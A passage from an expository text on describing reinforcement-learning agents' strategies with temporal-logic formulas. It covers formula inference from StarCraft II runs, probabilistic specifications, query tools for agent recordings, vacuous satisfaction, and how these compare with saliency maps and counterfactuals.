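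where $\wedge$ means "and". The agent must eventually have the key and, from then on, eventually open the lock. The second $\mathsf{F}$ has to be inside the brackets. The similar formula $\mathsf{F}\,\text{key} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{open}$ requires both events but allows them in either order. For red and blue keys, the task becomes

$$\mathsf{F}\bigl(\text{red key} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{open red}\bigr) \vee \mathsf{F}\bigl(\text{blue key} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{open blue}\bigr)$$

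where $\vee$ means "or". An agent that always goes round the ice also satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{ice}$, while the one that takes the direct route does not. The formulas can therefore describe both the task and the difference between the two agents' ways of doing it.

### Inferring the formula from an agent's runs

To describe a trained agent's strategy with a formula, someone has to find one that fits its behaviour. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) do this in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, using recordings from the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands a small army and has to destroy the enemy's command centre. It can first capture one of two other buildings to gain reinforcements. One of these, the Starport, provides aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

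The procedure is as follows:

1. Describe every step of every run with 51 features chosen by hand, such as whether the command centre has defenders and whether the ground units are attacking it.
2. Group runs with similar patterns, since an agent may use different strategies in different situations.
3. Generate candidate formulas by filling in two templates. In one, a condition occurs and the agent then performs an action for a certain number of steps. In the other, the agent performs an action until it reaches a goal.
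4. Calculate how often each formula holds in the agent's runs and in those of an agent that acts at random.
5. Combine the best formulas into a strategy by looking for a feature that is the goal of one and the condition of another. For example, the agent attacks until it has aircraft, and once it has aircraft, it sends them to the command centre.

The comparison in step 4 filters out statements that are true of any agent. If a formula holds in a share $p$ of the agent's runs and a smaller share $q$ of the random runs, its score is

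$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A formula that holds in 90% of the agent's runs and 10% of the random runs scores 1.76, and one that holds in half of each scores 0.

Sequeira and colleagues also had to relax the operators, because a single exception makes an "always" formula false, even if the agent performs the action 95% of the time. They allowed formulas such as "at least 90% of the time".

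#### Recovering a known strategy

To check the method, they wrote an expert agent whose rules they knew, and recorded 1,000 runs each of this expert, a trained agent and a random one. The table compares three of the expert's rules with formulas that the program found. Each percentage is for the group of runs in which the program found that formula.

| Rule in the expert's program | Inferred formula | Expert's runs | Random runs |
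|---|---|---|---|
| If there are aircraft, attack the command centre with them alone | Once it has aircraft, they target the command centre for 60 steps | 100% | 0% |
| If the centre lane is open and the command centre undefended, attack it | Once the command centre is undefended, ground units target it for 60 steps | 78% | 1% |
| If no other rule applies, do nothing | Once the command centre has defenders, ground units do nothing for 200 steps | 34% | 0% |

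The program recovered much of the expert's strategy, but the researchers had made the test easier by using the expert's rules to help choose the features. Some of the formulas also describe very few runs. Sequeira and colleagues report that the program discovered the role of relative strength, which the expert's rules take into account. In one formula they cite, the expert attacks the command centre for 50 steps once it has the advantage, but this formula holds in only about five (2%) of the 245 runs in its group.

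The trained agent was a harder case because it played badly, destroying the command centre in 13% of its runs, against the expert's 52%. The formulas showed a clear plan in one group of 158 runs. In 99% of those runs, the agent attacked until it had aircraft, and in 54% it then attacked with the aircraft until the command centre was destroyed.

In the agent's largest group of runs, its units often wandered around the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues interpret this as indecision, arguing that the program would otherwise have found a formula for it. That doesn't follow, because none of the 51 features records whether a unit is in the middle of the map. Sequeira and colleagues also didn't test whether the formulas help people understand an agent better.

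### Formulas with probabilities

Chance can make good and bad policies produce some of the same runs. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore infer formulas about how likely a kind of run is. In their example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without touching a decoration, and the floor near the coffee is slippery. A possible formula is

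$$P_{\geq 0.9}\bigl[\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{office})\bigr] \wedge P_{\geq 0.9}\bigl[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{decoration}\bigr]$$

It requires a probability of at least 0.9 for delivering the coffee and also for avoiding the decoration.

Their program, PriTL, receives some policies labelled desirable and others labelled undesirable. It searches for the shortest formula that is true of every desirable policy and false of every undesirable one:

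1. It builds formulas in order of length and discards duplicates, such as "eventually eventually $a$". It also limits how deeply operators can be nested, because people find formulas with more than three levels hard to interpret.
2. For each formula, it calculates the exact probability under every policy and looks for a threshold between the two groups. If the desirable policies deliver the coffee with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 and the undesirable ones with 0.6 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.9 separates them.
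3. If no single formula works, it joins several with "and" or "or".

Roy and colleagues report that PriTL found short, descriptive formulas for policies trained on various tasks and for variants of a probabilistic protocol. Exact probabilities are more reliable than counts from a limited number of runs, but calculating them requires a complete, finite-state model of the environment.

The shortest formula also depends on the undesirable policies. If they all avoided the decoration too, the formula would not include it, even if the desirable policies had learned to avoid it with great difficulty. PriTL therefore explains how one set of policies differs from another, which is useful for choosing between them but may leave out a goal they share. Similarly, the StarCraft formulas show how the trained agent differs from a random one.

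### Letting people ask the questions

Temporal logic can also help people find the behaviour they want to see. Amitai and colleagues built ASQ-IT, which turns choices from drop-down menus into formulas and searches a library of recordings for matching clips. In a driving simulation, a user might ask for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4, then narrow the search to clips in which it stays behind another car throughout. The menus allow 30,000 queries, and users don't have to read or write any logic.

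In one study, laypeople could understand and formulate such queries. In another, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in agents with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. Amitai and colleagues observed that these participants formed hypotheses about an agent and then confirmed or rejected them. But the system searches only existing recordings, so a query without a match doesn't prove that the agent would never behave that way.

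Another kind of query asks why something doesn't happen. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, consider a team of rescue robots and a user who wonders why robots I and II don't clear an obstacle together first, with robot II putting out a fire on its own afterwards. Their program translates the question into

$$P_{>0}\bigl[\mathsf{F}(\text{obstacle by I and II} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{fire by II})\bigr]$$

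and checks whether any run in a model built from the robots' recorded behaviour follows this order. If none does, it collects more runs, starting from the situations that come closest to the user's plan. If it still finds none, it compares situations in which the robots complete the failed task with those in which they don't, and reports what was missing, such as the help of another robot.

The method handled teams of up to nine agents and usually answered within seconds. In a user study, participants answered significantly more questions correctly with its explanations than with those of an adapted earlier method. However, a plan counts as possible if its probability is above zero, even if the agents would follow it only once in a thousand runs. A failed search shows only that the agents probably can't carry out the plan under their current policy.

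### True formulas that don't describe the goal

A formula can fit every run of an agent without describing its goal. On the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always next to the end wall, so "it goes right until it reaches the coin" and "it goes right until it reaches the wall" would hold in almost the same runs and get almost the same score. Comparing the agent with a random one can't separate these formulas, because a random agent rarely reaches either the coin or the wall. Separating them would require levels with the coin somewhere else. If the list of features included the coin but not the wall, the program would return the wrong goal with a high score and no sign of an alternative.

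A formula can also hold *vacuously*, which means that part of it has no effect on whether it is true. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, illustrates this with a grid of ice and holes. The agent has to reach a goal, avoid the holes, and visit a reset square if it ever steps on an activation square:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{hole} \wedge \mathsf{G}\bigl(\text{act} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{reset}\bigr)$$

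Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square. The other avoids the activation square, so the rule about resetting never applies. Both routes satisfy the formula, but an observer who concluded from the formula that the agent activates and then resets would be wrong about the second route.

Bacchiani tests for this by asking whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. The last part would then require the agent never to step on the activation square. The second route passes this stricter requirement, so the reset rule made no difference to it. The *vacuity score* is the share of successful runs in which the rule makes no difference:

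$$V = 1 - \Pr(\text{the rule was needed} \mid \text{the formula holds})$$

If a policy takes the second route in 70% of its successful runs, its score is 0.7. Bacchiani checks whether the policy could have behaved differently by comparing this score with the lowest one possible for a policy that meets a required success rate. The lowest score here is 0, because a policy can always take the first route, so the 0.7 comes from what the agent learned, not from the layout of the grid.

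In other cases, the environment leaves the agent no choice. For the key-and-lock agent, the formula $\neg\text{open}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{key}$ means that it doesn't open the lock until it has the key. This is true of any agent that fetches a key, however it chooses its route, because the lock doesn't open without one.

Bacchiani's audit is mainly for formulas that guide an agent's training. Developers may also want to know whether a rule in the formula influenced what the agent learned. Bacchiani proves that removing the rule, training again and comparing the results can be misleading if some policy satisfies the full formula with certainty and the reward depends only on satisfying the formula, because that policy is then also optimal without the rule. On the ice, both routes earn the full reward with or without the reset rule, so if the two trainings end in different routes, the cause may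 be chance.

Sequeira and colleagues infer formulas from templates that require the condition to occur at least once. This excludes statements that are true only because the condition never occurred, such as "whenever there are aircraft, they attack" for an agent that never had any aircraft. But if a template requires a behaviour only once, an agent can satisfy it by showing the behaviour once and doing something else every other time. A better description would report how often the condition occurred and how often the behaviour followed.

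### What feature-level methods still do better

Descriptions of whole runs can miss flaws that hardly affect ordinary play, such as the Space Invaders agent's inability to see its own ship. Generated counterfactual states revealed that flaw but videos did not, and policy summaries are also videos. A formula about moving, shooting and hitting aliens might well be true of both the flawed agent and the normal one.

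Feature-level methods also don't need someone to list the relevant concepts in advance. A blur-based saliency map scores every part of the screen, including parts that nobody thought important, such as pixels that encode the right move. A formula can include those pixels only if someone has already defined them as a feature.

A counterfactual can exactly answer a question about one decision. For example, it can give the value at which a robot would have repeated an exercise. A formula describing the robot's usual behaviour might be true of most runs but wrong about the run in question.

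The Pong agents show how the two kinds of method can work together. The formula "the agent keeps its paddle level with the ball until it returns the ball" would be true in ordinary games whether the agent followed the ball or the opponent's paddle. The saliency maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which gives a researcher a reason to add that paddle to the list of features and record games in which it stands still. In those games, the formula would be false for an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle.
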